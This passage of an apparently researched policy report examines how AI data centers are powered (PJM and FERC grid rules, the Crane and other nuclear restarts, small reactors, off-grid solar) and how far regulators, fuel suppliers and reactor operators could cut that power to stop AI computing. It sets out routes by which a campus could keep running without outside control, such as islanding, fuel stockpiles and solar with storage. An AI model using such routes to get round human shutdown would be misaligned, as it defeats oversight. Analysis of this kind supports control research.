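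The first time the equipment fails to work properly, PJM will suspend the service for up to 120 days. After a second such failure, or a second failure to follow an order to cut demand, PJM must end the service. The data center could then return to the grid only on ordinary network service, once any necessary upgrades were complete. PJM had wanted to end the service after the first failure.

These penalties take away the data center's right to draw on the grid, but they don't shut down the plant beside it, so a gas plant could physically keep the chips running. However, a plant that stays on the grid must have a transmission customer for its data center, so the owner would presumably have to buy ordinary service or disconnect the plant from the grid.

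### The 50 MW limit on netting

FERC also changed an older rule for customers with generation behind the meter. PJM bases its transmission charges on demand at the busiest times of the year, and the old rule let customers subtract whatever their own generators were supplying, a practice called *netting*. A 500 MW data center that met all its own demand at those times would have paid no transmission charges.

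The new limit is 50 MW per location, so the same data center would pay for 450 MW if it took ordinary network service. It could also choose one of the new services and accept a limit on its draw. Generators with a contract in place by December 18, 2025, can keep the old rule until the contract ends.

The limit is about planning as well as charges. FERC found that PJM's planning didn't fully account for customers with their own generation, so if their generators failed, the grid might suddenly have to supply demand nobody had planned for. FERC also told PJM to require enough metering and data exchange to monitor how these data centers use the grid.

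Most of this is not yet in force. *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (Power Magazine, April 2026) gave 2027 as the earliest expected start for the full system. PJM has proposed starting the new services on June 1, 2029. FERC urged PJM to consider an earlier date and asked for an explanation in a filing due in August 2026.

### Six more proceedings

On the day of its June order, FERC opened six further proceedings, one for each regional grid operator it oversees. They cover PJM and the operators for New York, New England, California, the Midwest and the central states. Each operator had to show that its rules dealt properly with large loads or propose changes. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW. The PJM proceeding excludes co-location, which the earlier orders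 already cover.

Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would impose its own solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). Consumer advocates from five states complained that the order to PJM did not settle who would pay for grid upgrades (Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

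The major grid operators filed proposals on November 16. PJM wants to study requests from large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). If PJM keeps to that schedule, developers will have less reason to build their own plants.

That day PJM also proposed rules to stop data centers from leaving the grid abruptly. On July 22 a routine transmission disturbance had led nearly 3.9 GW of data centers to switch to their own generators, the largest such shift in PJM's history (PJM (2026)). PJM is concerned about grid stability, but the event also suggests that cutting grid power to a data center might not stop its computing.

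### Where federal authority ends

FERC regulates interstate transmission, wholesale electricity sales and the connection of power plants to the interstate grid. That authority still applies when a data center is on the plant's side of the connection. States regulate retail sales, including who may sell electricity to a data center. They also control where plants and lines can be built, and how utilities divide federally approved transmission costs among their customers.

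In December 2025, FERC declined to decide who has authority over connecting the data center itself, as opposed to the plant, to the interstate grid, and the question is still unsettled. Jurisdiction was also an issue in October 2026, when FERC rejected most of a PJM plan for large loads, partly because its provisions for cutting off data centers that lack matching new generation intruded on state authority (Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

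Local governments also influence where data centers are built. In February 2026, the commissioners of Montour County, Pennsylvania, unanimously refused to rezone farmland for a data center near another Talen plant, which burns gas. Good (2026) reports that they were concerned about affordability and the environment. Like New Mexico's refusal of the pipeline, this decision was about land and came before the data center was built.

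### What leaving the grid would change

A power plant co-located with a data center is still subject to grid rules. PJM can study the arrangement before it starts, meter it, charge for services and limit how much power the data center draws. These powers exist to protect reliability and share costs, so they give PJM no clear authority to stop a data center because of what its chips are computing.

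The June order also accepted a PJM rule that lets a plant's owner avoid naming a transmission customer by disconnecting the plant from PJM and supplying the data center in island operation. PJM would then have no grid service to suspend or draw to limit. FERC would lose most of its authority over the arrangement because the plant would no longer use interstate transmission or sell wholesale power. The state could still regulate a sale between the plant's owner and the data center, and a gas plant would still need an air permit and fuel.

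A reactor like those at Susquehanna could not realistically leave the grid, since it needs the grid to operate. A gas plant could, but its owner would lose backup power and the income from selling spare electricity, and would need extra generators to cover breakdowns. PJM's charges are probably too small, compared with AI revenue, to justify leaving. A delay of several years in getting grid service could be a much stronger reason.

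## The Three Mile Island restart and small reactors

Constellation Energy is restarting Unit 1 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, down the Susquehanna River from Amazon's campus, and Microsoft has agreed to buy its output. The reactor will feed the public grid. Technology companies have also signed contracts for small reactors that might one day run without the grid, or with far fewer staff than today's reactors need.

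### Reopening Unit 1

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island destroyed the plant's second reactor but left Unit 1 unharmed. Unit 1 ran until September 2019, when its owner closed it because it couldn't compete with cheap natural gas. Five years later Constellation announced that it would restart the 835 MW reactor and rename it the Crane Clean Energy Center. Microsoft will buy power equal to the plant's entire production for 20 years, at prices above today's levels, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TMI owner says Pa. nuclear plant is on track to reopen* (2026).

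Most of the plant was still in good condition. Moore, who leads the licensing work for Constellation, reports in *Returning the Crane Clean Energy Center to an Operating License Basis* that workers had drained and switched off most systems but had removed no major components. The steam generators, which use the reactor's heat to make steam for the turbine, dated only from 2009, and inspectors found nothing abnormal in them in spring 2024.

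The restart required new main transformers. In *Resurrecting Three Mile Island*, Wald (2025) recounts that managers were so sure the reactor would never run again that they drained the oil from the main transformer and its spare. Nobody wanted the unusual design, even for free, so the company scrapped both. Replacing them costs $100 million. Hyundai built three new transformers in South Korea, and Constellation reinforced the bridge to the island to carry them. Crews are also repairing a partly dismantled cooling tower and restoring the original analog controls. In *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses toward 2027*, Hall (2026) puts the cost of the whole restart at $1.6 billion, of which a federal loan covers $1 billion.

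Constellation also needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors. Once an owner certifies that it has permanently closed a reactor and removed the fuel, its license no longer allows it to load fuel or run the reactor. The rules had no procedure for reversing this but did not prohibit it. Constellation asked for an exemption that would let it withdraw its certifications. It also requested three license amendments to restore the plant's operating rules, emergency plan and security plan.

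The company also has to rebuild its training program and control-room simulator, and five counties are updating their evacuation plans. Federal officials will evaluate an emergency exercise in February 2027, and final approval of the emergency plan depends on it.

The NRC finished its environmental review of the Crane restart in September 2026 and found no significant impact, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Panelists quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *RIC session addresses reactor restarts* expected the review of the plant to be ready by March 2027. Constellation plans to load fuel that spring. Its chief executive, Joe Dominguez, expects a restart in the second half of 2027, according to Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026). The original target was 2028.

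The grid connection delays that push data centers toward private power also threatened Crane. PJM warned that the plant might not be able to connect until 2031. In June 2026 FERC let Constellation transfer 760 MW of connection rights to Crane from another of its plants, near Philadelphia, as World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reports.

Microsoft's data centers are elsewhere, with no direct wire to Crane, so closing the reactor would not stop their computing.

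### Two other restarts

Two other US owners are bringing closed reactors back:

| Plant | Output | Closed | Main buyer | Status in late 2026 | Expected restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crane, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | 2019 | Microsoft | Under repair; license changes under NRC review | Second half of 2027 |
| Palisades, Michigan | 805 MW | 2022 | Rural electric cooperatives | Fuel loaded; final repairs and testing | No date announced |
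| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 MW | 2020 | Google | Loan and state certificate in place; NRC approval pending in September | Early 2029 |

Palisades is the closest to running, but its owner, Holtec, had aimed to restart it by the end of 2025. Holtec had to repair worn tubes in the steam generators. Then, in September 2026, a fuel assembly tipped over after the loading machine released it. Engineers designed and built a machine to retrieve it in two weeks. Combs (2026), in *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings*, reports that the NRC allowed the retrieval in October.

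That month the US energy secretary predicted a restart before 2027, but Holtec gave no date (EconoTimes, *Holtec Gives No Palisades Restart Date Despite Wright's Forecast*, 2026). By November 30, all 204 fuel assemblies were in place and the reactor was in cold shutdown, with its cooling water below 93°C (World Nuclear News, *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart*, 2026). Holtec still had to test the safety systems, heat the reactor to its working temperature and start the chain reaction.

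Duane Arnold has a 25-year contract with Google and a federal loan of up to $1.9 billion. It will also return its power to the grid, according to World Nuclear News' *US Department of Energy closes loan for Duane Arnold restart* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US lends $1.9bn to restart Duane Arnold for Google* that Google will take most of the output.

The three reactors total about 2.3 GW, less than the 2.8 GW of fuel cells that Oracle has ordered for Project Jupiter alone.

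### Refueling every two years

Most US reactors shut down every 18 or 24 months so that workers can replace a third to a half of the fuel. This usually takes three to six weeks, and crews also use the time to inspect and repair equipment they can't reach while the reactor is running. At Crane, 1,500 to 2,000 workers will come in about every two years, according to Hall. Many are specialists who move from plant to plant, so a single owner would struggle to replace them.

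A reactor that shuts down for 30 days every two years is unavailable about 4 percent of the time, even if it never breaks down. Based on Thomas's estimate of AI income, an 835 MW data center with no other supply would lose about $690–820 million in revenue during each outage. A data center that relies on a reactor therefore needs a second source of power or permission to draw on the grid.

Crane's fuel will come from Framatome's factory in Richland, Washington. The only other US factories that make fuel for large commercial reactors are Westinghouse's in South Carolina and Global Nuclear Fuel's in North Carolina. Changing suppliers can take years because fuel assemblies have to fit a particular reactor and the NRC has to accept the safety analysis for a new fuel design.

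Withholding fuel would still be a slow way to stop a reactor. A newly refueled reactor could run for up to two years, which is longer than most training runs, and then for some weeks more at declining power. Withholding refueling crews would take just as long to work.

### Who can run a reactor

Federal regulations require anyone who operates a reactor's controls to hold an individual license from the NRC, except trainees supervised by a licensed operator.

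NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* traces the requirement for a minimum crew on every shift to a 1983 rule. A plant with one running reactor needs at least four licensed people on each shift: two operators and two senior operators, who can direct the others. A licensed person must be at the controls at all times, and a senior operator must also be in the control room.

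Filling four positions around the clock takes 35,040 hours of work a year. If each person spends 1,800 hours a year on shift, the plant needs about 20 people to meet the minimum. Constellation is training about 90 operators for Crane, which leaves room for illness, retraining and other duties.

Licensed operators are hard to replace. Each license covers a particular plant or group of similar reactors, and training usually takes well over a year. Operators must also work regular shifts, and those who fall short must complete at least 40 hours under supervision before resuming their duties (eCFR).

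If enough of a reactor's operators refused to work, the owner would have to shut it down. This gives a few dozen employees unusual power over any data center that depends on the reactor. Owners prepare for strikes by keeping some managers and instructors licensed, so a walkout would have to include them too to force a shutdown. Workers at gas plants have much less leverage. NYDIG, for example, expected nobody to be on site during normal operation of its engines in Montana.

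### Decay heat

Operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds by dropping neutron-absorbing control rods into the core. This emergency stop is called a *trip*. The fuel keeps producing heat afterward because splitting uranium leaves behind radioactive atoms that continue to decay.

A standard approximation gives this *decay heat* as a share of the reactor's full thermal power:

share = 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

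Here *t* is the number of seconds since the trip and *T* is the number of seconds the reactor ran before it. NRC's *Christopher M. Crane Clean Energy Center* lists the reactor's thermal power as 2,568 MW, about three times its electrical output. After a two-year run, the formula gives:

| Time since the trip | Share of full thermal power | Heat at Crane |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | 165 MW |
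| 1 hour | 1.1% | 28 MW |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 13 MW |
| 30 days | 0.16% | 4 MW |

An hour after the reactor shut down, the heat from its fuel could still boil away about 12 liters of water a second. If pumps don't replace the water, the fuel can melt. In 1979, Three Mile Island's Unit 2 shut down automatically within seconds of the first fault, but it lost cooling water over the next few hours and about half its core melted.

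### Why today's reactors need the grid

After a reactor shuts down, its cooling pumps still need electricity, which its own generator can no longer supply. The NRC's design criteria therefore call for two physically independent connections to the grid, with on-site generators, usually diesel, as backup. Crane is older than those criteria, but its license has long imposed similar requirements.

Licenses also limit how long a reactor can run when those connections fail. Under the NRC's standard terms, an owner has 72 hours to restore a connection if one of the two fails, or 24 hours to restore at least one if both fail. If the owner misses the deadline, the reactor must stop within 6 hours and reach cold shutdown within 36. A reactor under these terms could therefore run for at most about 30 hours without the grid. The NRC lets some plants calculate longer limits for certain failures.

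Most US reactors would stop much sooner. When the grid fails, a reactor's generator has nowhere to send most of its power, and the large pumps that circulate the cooling water may lose power. Nine US reactors tripped in the August 2003 blackout.

Some reactors in Ontario stayed hot at reduced power during the same blackout and reconnected within hours. French reactors can also disconnect from the grid and power only their own equipment. So a large reactor can run without the grid if its designers plan for it, but a US owner would still need the NRC to change the license.

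Cutting a reactor's grid connections would be a dangerous way to stop a data center, because the plant would then depend on its backup generators to cool the fuel. It would be safer to disconnect the data center and keep the reactor connected to the grid. If the reactor also had to stop, its operators could shut it down while the grid powered the cooling pumps.

### Ordering a reactor to shut down

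The NRC can order a reactor to shut down immediately if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires a shutdown, or that the owner deliberately broke the rules. The owner can request a hearing and ask for the order to be suspended, but must obey it in the meantime.

The NRC used this power in 1987 at Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant farther down the Susquehanna. On March 24 it received a report that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Its investigators found that operators on at least one shift had slept or failed to pay attention over months, and that supervisors knew. On March 31 the NRC ordered the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to shut down Unit 3 and to keep Unit 2, which was already closed for refueling, shut down.

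Both reactors stayed shut down for more than two years. Philadelphia Electric had to convince the NRC that it had fixed problems in both its management and its control room, and the company's top executives left. Unit 2 restarted in spring 1989 and Unit 3 late that year. The NRC also fined the company $1.25 million.

The process took a week from complaint to order, and the reactors stayed shut while the company made its case. In Southaven, xAI's turbines ran for more than a year while regulators, residents and judges argued about permits. The NRC can act faster because a reactor can't legally run without an NRC license and the agency stations inspectors at every operating plant. Those inspectors also make a reactor much harder to run in secret than a gas plant.

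This power depends on the NRC having enough staff. Ray McKinley, who directs reactor safety for the agency's northeastern region, told a public meeting in July 2026 that staffing levels had created challenges over the previous year, but that he expected a thorough review of Crane (Hall).

Operators can stop a reactor without waiting for the NRC. Automatic systems shut the reactor down when temperature, pressure or power goes outside set limits. If those systems fail, the operators must shut it down themselves, and plant rules let them do so without asking management. If a reactor exceeds one of the safety limits in its license, the owner must shut it down and can't restart it without the NRC's approval.

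All of these powers concern the reactor. An NRC order based on what a customer's chips were doing would be new, and the owner would probably challenge it as outside the agency's role. The Atomic Energy Act gives the NRC a broader power if Congress declares a war or national emergency. The agency can then suspend any reactor's license when it judges this necessary for national defense and security.

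### The small-reactor contracts

Small reactors typically produce less than 300 MW each. Developers hope to build many of them to one design, partly in factories. Three technology companies have signed prominent deals:

| Buyer and developer | Planned capacity | Where the power would go | Progress toward a plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Kairos Power | Up to 500 MW by 2035 | First 50 MW to the grid in Tennessee | Construction permit for the first power plant; smaller test reactor under construction |
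| Amazon and X-energy | 320 MW at first, up to 960 MW, in Washington State | Grid | Agreement signed; no NRC construction permit |
| Meta and TerraPower | Up to eight reactors, 2.8 GW | Grid | Agreement signed; no NRC construction permit |
| Meta and Oklo | 1.2 GW in Ohio | Grid | Agreement signed; no NRC construction permit |

None of these deals had produced electricity by late 2026. Even a developer with a construction permit usually needs a separate operating license before loading fuel.

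News of a permit can also make a data center deal look further along than it is. On November 9, 2026, the NRC issued a construction permit for X-energy's Xe-100 reactor (Patel, 2026, *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow's Xe-100 HTGR*). That permit covers a plant that will supply power and heat to a Dow chemical factory (Canary Media, *Another novel nuclear project gets green light to start construction*). Amazon's project uses the same design, so it benefits from the NRC's technical review, but it still needs its own permit.

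It was the third permit of the year for an advanced reactor (NRC, 2026). TerraPower received one in March for its first plant, in Wyoming, which will supply a utility. In September the NRC approved a small reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility (Rowe, 2026, *US approves first small modular nuclear reactor construction permit*).

### Longer fuel cycles and scarcer fuel

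Oklo says its reactor could run for ten years or more between refuelings. A campus with reactors like that would rarely need refueling crews, and if its fuel supply were cut off just after loading, it could still run for a decade.

The Xe-100 refuels while it runs. Its fuel balls, called pebbles, move slowly down through the reactor, and machines add new ones at the top each day. This avoids refueling outages but makes a steady supply of fuel more important. A conventional reactor starts each cycle with enough fuel to run for 18 or 24 months, but a pebble reactor holds little in reserve. Unless the owner stockpiled pebbles, the reactor's output would probably start to decline within weeks or months of the last delivery.

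The reactors in the Amazon and Meta deals, like Kairos's, also use uranium enriched to a higher level than conventional plants use. Russia was the only commercial-scale supplier when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and TerraPower delayed its Wyoming plant by at least two years because it had no other source. US production is growing but still small. Until it expands, governments and a few fuel companies will have more influence over whether these reactors can start than over whether large reactors can keep running.

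### Fewer operators and less need for the grid

The NRC had begun to relax its staffing requirements before the latest rules. In 2021 it accepted a plan by NuScale, a small-reactor developer, for three licensed operators to run up to twelve reactors from one control room.

Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules, goes further by letting an applicant propose how many operators its plant needs and what qualifications they should have, instead of following a fixed minimum (NRC). The plan must explain how the crew will get help from someone with engineering expertise when a problem falls outside its training (eCFR).

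Part 53 also creates "generally licensed reactor operators" for plants that can stay safe without human action. The plant's owner trains and qualifies these operators under an NRC-approved program, so they don't need individual NRC licenses. In an emergency that threatens the public, one of them can approve a departure from the license terms, as a senior operator can (eCFR).

The NRC's 2024 proposal for these rules would have allowed such operators to work away from the reactor, as long as they could shut it down remotely. A company could then run reactors at several campuses from one control center. Fewer workers would be able to stop the computing by refusing to work, but each could stop more of it. The control center would also need a secure communications link to every site.

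Small reactors could further reduce the need for the grid. Many can remove their decay heat without powered pumps, because air or cooling fluid circulates naturally around a hot core. The NRC has approved a NuScale design that doesn't depend on outside electricity for safety. An owner with several such reactors could run a campus in island operation and still comply with the rules that apply to today's plants.

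The owner would still need spare capacity. Oklo's reactors are designed to produce about 75 MW each, so a 1 GW campus would need 14 of them, plus at least one spare. It would also need batteries to smooth swings in the chips' demand and a way to restart after a complete shutdown. These are cost and engineering problems, though, and the NRC might have no safety reason to insist on a grid connection.

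### Authorization by the Energy Department

The NRC could also lose some authority if another agency approves the reactor. The Department of Energy can authorize some reactors itself, mainly for research, testing and its own use. In 2025 President Trump ordered the department to speed up approvals for new designs, and Oklo chose to seek the department's approval for its first plant, at the department's laboratory in Idaho.

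The Department of Energy still oversees reactors of this kind and can shut them down, but it also promotes nuclear power. The president can fire the energy secretary at will, while NRC commissioners have fixed terms and are supposed to be more independent. Trump weakened that distinction in June 2025 by dismissing a commissioner.

The department's approval doesn't let a company build ordinary commercial reactors wherever it wants, but it may make later NRC approvals easier. In October 2026, the NRC finalized a rule that lets commercial applicants reuse analyses and test data from reactors authorized by the Energy Department or the military (Patel (2026), in *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). The NRC also proposed a 553-page overhaul of its licensing rules that July (Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

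In another 2025 order, Trump told the energy secretary to designate AI data centers at Energy Department sites as "critical defense facilities" where appropriate. If the department also authorized the reactors that supplied them, it would be responsible for both the reactors' safety and keeping the data centers running.

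## Solar power with batteries at the data center

Of all the private power sources for a data center, solar panels with batteries would give outsiders the fewest ways to cut off its power, because they need no fuel deliveries. A gas-fired campus with no fuel store stops soon after its pipeline closes, and a reactor needs new fuel about every two years. However, a large AI campus would need tens of square miles of panels, and none is known to run on solar panels and batteries alone.

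### How much equipment 100 MW takes

A data center that draws a steady 100 MW uses 2,400 MWh a day. If its solar panels power it directly for eight hours, its batteries must deliver 1,600 MWh over the other sixteen. The batteries lose about 10 percent of the energy put into them, so the panels have to produce about 2,580 MWh a day, with 800 MWh for immediate use and 1,780 MWh to charge the batteries.

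Solar panels reach their rated power only in strong sun. A panel's *capacity factor* is its average output as a share of its rated power. At a capacity factor of 25 percent, a reasonable figure for a sunny site, each megawatt yields 6 MWh a day, so the campus needs 430 MW of panels.

That design works only on average days. If clouds cut the panels' output to 30 percent for three days, the campus would fall short by about 1,630 MWh a day. To cover that shortfall from storage, it would need about 6,500 MWh of batteries instead of 1,600. The owner could instead install 1,430 MW of panels, which would meet the load even under cloud but waste most of their output in good weather.

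*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of the problem, simulates solar campuses hour by hour. Its results favor extra panels. One design, for a southern California site with a maximum load of 65.3 MW, has 447 MW of panels and 1,056 MWh of batteries. The table scales this design up to a maximum load of 100 MW.

| Design for 100 MW | Panels | Batteries |
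|---|---|---|
| Average days only | 430 MW | 1,600 MWh |
| Three cloudy days, covered by batteries | 430 MW | 6,500 MWh |
| Three cloudy days, covered by panels | 1,430 MW | 1,600 MWh |
| Newkirk and colleagues' design, scaled up | 685 MW | 1,620 MWh |

The scaled design is meant to meet the full load in 99 percent of hours. A steady 100 MW load would need somewhat more equipment, because the chips in the model draw less than the maximum on average.

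Newkirk and colleagues assume that solar panels need 4.17 acres per megawatt. At that density, the 685 MW of panels for a 100 MW data center would cover about 4.5 square miles, and a 1 GW campus would need ten times as much land. Project Jupiter's developers plan to install 2.45 GW of fuel cells on a 1,400-acre site, which would hold enough panels for a data center of only about 49 MW.

The cost of solar power with batteries depends more on a site's worst stretch of weather than on its total sunlight. Newkirk and colleagues compared a dry site in western Colorado with a foggy one in northern California that gets about the same sunlight over a year. Solar power cost $0.21 per kilowatt-hour in Colorado and $0.61 in California, because the California site's worst five days were much darker.

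### Why designers keep some gas

A small gas plant can supply power during rare long cloudy periods that would otherwise require much more equipment. In the 100 MW example, covering three cloudy days would take about 4,900 MWh of additional batteries. At an illustrative $200 per kilowatt-hour, they would cost almost $1 billion, and a fourth day would add about $325 million. A 100 MW gas plant would cost about $500 million at the rate Holbrook and colleagues give, and it could run for as long as the clouds lasted.

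*Optimizing Microgrid Composition for Sustainable Data Centers* (Irion, Wiesner and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in simulations of a 1.62 MW load in Berkeley, California. With 12 MW of solar panels and 37.5 MWh of batteries, the site could supply 92 percent of its own electricity. Adding 9 MW of wind turbines and another 15 MWh of batteries raised the share to 99.6 percent. Reaching 99.95 percent took 30 MW of wind, 40 MW of solar and 60 MWh of batteries. That is more than three times the generating capacity of the 99.6 percent mix, to supply less than half a percent more of the site's electricity. The search minimized carbon emissions, not cost, so a cheaper mix may exist.

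The idea of a mostly solar AI campus with gas backup became prominent in December 2024, when Baranko and four colleagues published an industry study of off-grid solar microgrids. Using an hourly model to balance solar output, batteries and demand, they estimated that a 90 percent solar system would produce power for about $109 per megawatt-hour, compared with $86 for gas turbines alone. For a 100 MW load, the difference is about $20 million a year, which is small next to the income from AI computing. They expected such a site to take about two years to permit and build, and found enough suitable land in the Southwest for more than 1,200 GW.

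*AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (Reinhardt, 2025) considers the same mix of 90 percent solar and 10 percent gas. Its example, a 500 MW site from the earlier study, would need 19.7 square miles of solar farms with roughly 5 million panels, and a gas plant covering 0.04 square miles.

Reinhardt works for a company that wants to supply software for these sites, but he acknowledged in August 2025 that the approach was unproven and that he knew of no data center using it. He proposed running a 1 MW site for several months, repeating the test with deliberate faults, and then moving on to 10 MW and 100 MW. He wrote that operators are used to steady utility power and would want "ironclad evidence" before committing to a variable source.

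A campus with this mix would depend far less on its pipeline than Project Jupiter will. If the gas supply stopped, the operator would lose about a tenth of the year's electricity, mostly in cloudy weather, and could reduce computing to match. The operator could also store gas on site. At the efficiency of NYDIG's turbine in North Dakota, a 100 MW campus would burn about 850 million cubic feet a year to generate 10 percent of its electricity. A tank holding one billion cubic feet would therefore last more than a year, compared with 2.6 days for all of Project Jupiter.

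Some designers would replace the gas with hydrogen. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025) proposes a 1 GW off-grid campus that stores energy as hydrogen, because batteries alone can't economically cover the gap between summer and winter. This would eliminate the remaining fuel deliveries but add another large plant to build and maintain.

### When delay has a price

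Newkirk and colleagues compared solar power with gas and grid power at 4,317 locations across the continental United States. Each simulated campus had 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a maximum load of about 131 MW. The on-site plants had to meet the full load in 99 percent of hours. The researchers used a computer search to find the cheapest design of each type over 25 years of operation.

Solar panels, batteries and chips all use direct current (DC), but a conventional solar plant uses *inverters* to convert the power to alternating current (AC) for distribution. An all-DC plant avoids these inverters and wastes less energy. In a modeled comparison of the two designs, the all-DC plant was 18 percent cheaper on average.

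Before they counted delay, the grid was usually the cheapest option. They then added the value of the computing lost while the campus waited for power:

adjusted cost = (construction + operation + lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

The formula discounts both costs and electricity by 7 percent a year. The researchers valued lost computing at $2.40 per chip-hour, the rental price of an H100, so a year's delay costs the campus $2.1 billion. They assumed a solar plant takes two years to build, a gas plant four, and a grid connection between two and a half and five, depending on the region.

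With these assumptions, all-DC solar was the cheapest choice in 85 percent of locations, the grid in 15 percent, and gas in almost none. When the time for gas was cut to three years, solar was cheapest in 55.6 percent of locations, gas in 35.2 percent, and the grid in 9.2 percent.

A site in southeastern Colorado shows how much the delay matters:

| Power source | Cost per kilowatt-hour | Cost including lost computing |
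|---|---|---|
| All-DC solar | $0.29 | $0.73 |
| Conventional AC solar | $0.37 | $0.82 |
| Gas | $0.17 | $1.26 |

Some of the equipment for the all-DC design is not yet on the market. But conventional solar also beats gas in this example, so the advantage over gas doesn't depend on the new equipment.

The assumed delay for gas is much harder to accept. It fits a plant waiting for new turbines, but many developers have found generators they can get running sooner. xAI had gas generators on-site about a month after work began in Memphis. The study didn't model several options that developers are choosing, including piston engines, fuel cells and a mix of solar and gas.

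The price of lost computing is also probably too high, because a chip's rental price includes the cost of buying the chip, and a company waiting for power can delay that purchase. If owning and housing each chip cost $1 an hour, the real loss would be $1.40 per chip-hour. Newkirk and colleagues calculate that, at the median location, solar is a better choice than the grid only if a chip-hour is worth more than $1.61. At $1.40, the grid would be the better choice in more than half the country.

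*Beyond the Grid* (Curcio, 2026) compared nine on-site technologies with grid power, including costs that simpler estimates leave out, such as standby charges, and concluded that "nothing beats the wire." Newkirk and colleagues reached a different overall conclusion, but they also found that the grid is usually cheapest for a developer who can wait for a connection.

The reliability results are more robust and matter for control. Raising the share of hours with full power from 90 to 99 percent was worth the cost in every climate zone tested except Seattle's. Going beyond 99.9 percent was not worth it in any zone. An owner who trains models could therefore reasonably accept 99 percent, which means about 88 hours a year without full power.

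Most developers still start with gas. In the phased campus that Ghosh and colleagues propose, gas generators and batteries supply the first buildings after about two years. The developer adds solar only in the final phase, when the campus is also due to connect to the grid. Gas equipment takes up little land and runs at night, so a developer can start with a small site and add generators as the chips arrive.

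### What companies have built

The best operating example is a small one at battery recycler Redwood Materials' campus in Sparks, Nevada, where Crusoe has run AI chips on solar power and second-hand electric car batteries since June 2025. The site started with 2,000 chips, according to Energy Connects' *Crusoe, Redwood Partner on Data Center Powered by Used Batteries*. Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* reports that Crusoe's chief executive said the first deployment took about four months to get running.

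The batteries can deliver 12 MW and store 63 MWh. Crusoe (2026) reports that the system was available 99.2 percent of the time in its first seven months, which implies about 40 hours of downtime. Backup power from the grid raised the availability of Crusoe's cloud service to 99.9 percent. The site appears able to run without the grid at its original size, though Crusoe chose not to depend on that.

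Crusoe plans to add 20 modular data centers to the original four, for a total of about 20 MW, on the same energy system. At full load, all 24 would drain the batteries in about three hours and need more power than the system can deliver. The solar array covers 20 acres (Cavness, 2025, *Powering AI's future*). Even with panels packed twice as densely as Newkirk and colleagues assume, it would produce only about 60 MWh a day, while the expanded site could use 480 MWh. Unless the companies add many more panels, most of the power will have to come from the grid.

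Google's co-located projects with the energy developer Intersect are much larger. In June 2026 Google and Intersect announced the Meitner Energy Center in the Texas Panhandle. Its data center will stand beside wind, solar, gas and battery plants totaling more than a gigawatt, Patel (2026) reported in *Power Magazine*. Another of their projects, in Haskell County, puts a data center beside a new solar and battery plant.

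The announced capacity doesn't establish that either site could run islanded (disconnected from the grid). At Meitner, that depends on how much of the gigawatt is gas, how many hours the batteries last, and whether the equipment can hold voltage and frequency steady on its own. The gas makes islanding more plausible there than at a site with only solar and batteries.

Trinetti (2026), in *Google's Goodnight Data Centers*, reports that Google's Goodnight campus, also in the Panhandle, has approval to draw 525 MW from the grid and that a financial arrangement offsets this power against a 265.5 MW wind farm next door. The Texas grid operator can curtail the campus when the grid is short of power. Even in strong wind, the wind farm couldn't supply 525 MW, so the campus can't currently run at full load without the grid. A proposed 933 MW gas plant could make that possible.

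In Arkansas, Google has agreed to buy power from a project with 2.5 GW of solar and 2.9 GWh of batteries. Johnson (2026), in *Google inks deal for massive Arkansas solar and storage project*, reports that the project will feed the regional grid and is due for completion in 2029. Because it is in front of the meter, Google's data centers can't use it to run off-grid. If Google wired it directly to a data center, the batteries would support only about 180 MW off-grid at the southern California design's ratio of battery capacity to load, and probably less because Arkansas is cloudier.

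In May 2025, China's government set national rules for "direct green-power connections," in which a wind or solar plant supplies one customer over a dedicated line. Projects can be fully off-grid, but if a project keeps a grid connection, the customer must generally get at least 30 percent of its electricity from the plant, rising to 35 percent by 2030. A data center could meet the 30 percent minimum while drawing the other 70 percent from the grid, so a direct connection doesn't prove that it can run without the grid.

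### How long the equipment lasts and who makes it

Solar equipment wears out slowly. Newkirk and colleagues assume that panels last 25 years, losing 1 percent of their output in the first year and 0.55 percent a year after that. They also assume that the batteries will be replaced after 13 years, with about 89 percent of their capacity left. The solar company Erthos, which worked on the Nevada site, told Fierce Network that its systems last 40 years and their batteries about 20. Few large batteries of this kind have run long enough to test either battery estimate.

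An embargo on spare parts would therefore take much longer to affect a solar campus than one powered by gas turbines, which need major work within about three years of continuous running. An embargo would have more effect before the campus was finished. China makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels and nearly all the cathode material for the lithium iron phosphate batteries that most large storage projects use. US factories assemble many panels but import most of the cells. An industry expert told Newkirk and colleagues that a large battery order takes about a year to deliver through existing suppliers, and that building a new supply chain would take 18 to 36 months. Used car batteries, like those in Nevada, could get around such an embargo, but the supply is limited to the packs recyclers can collect.

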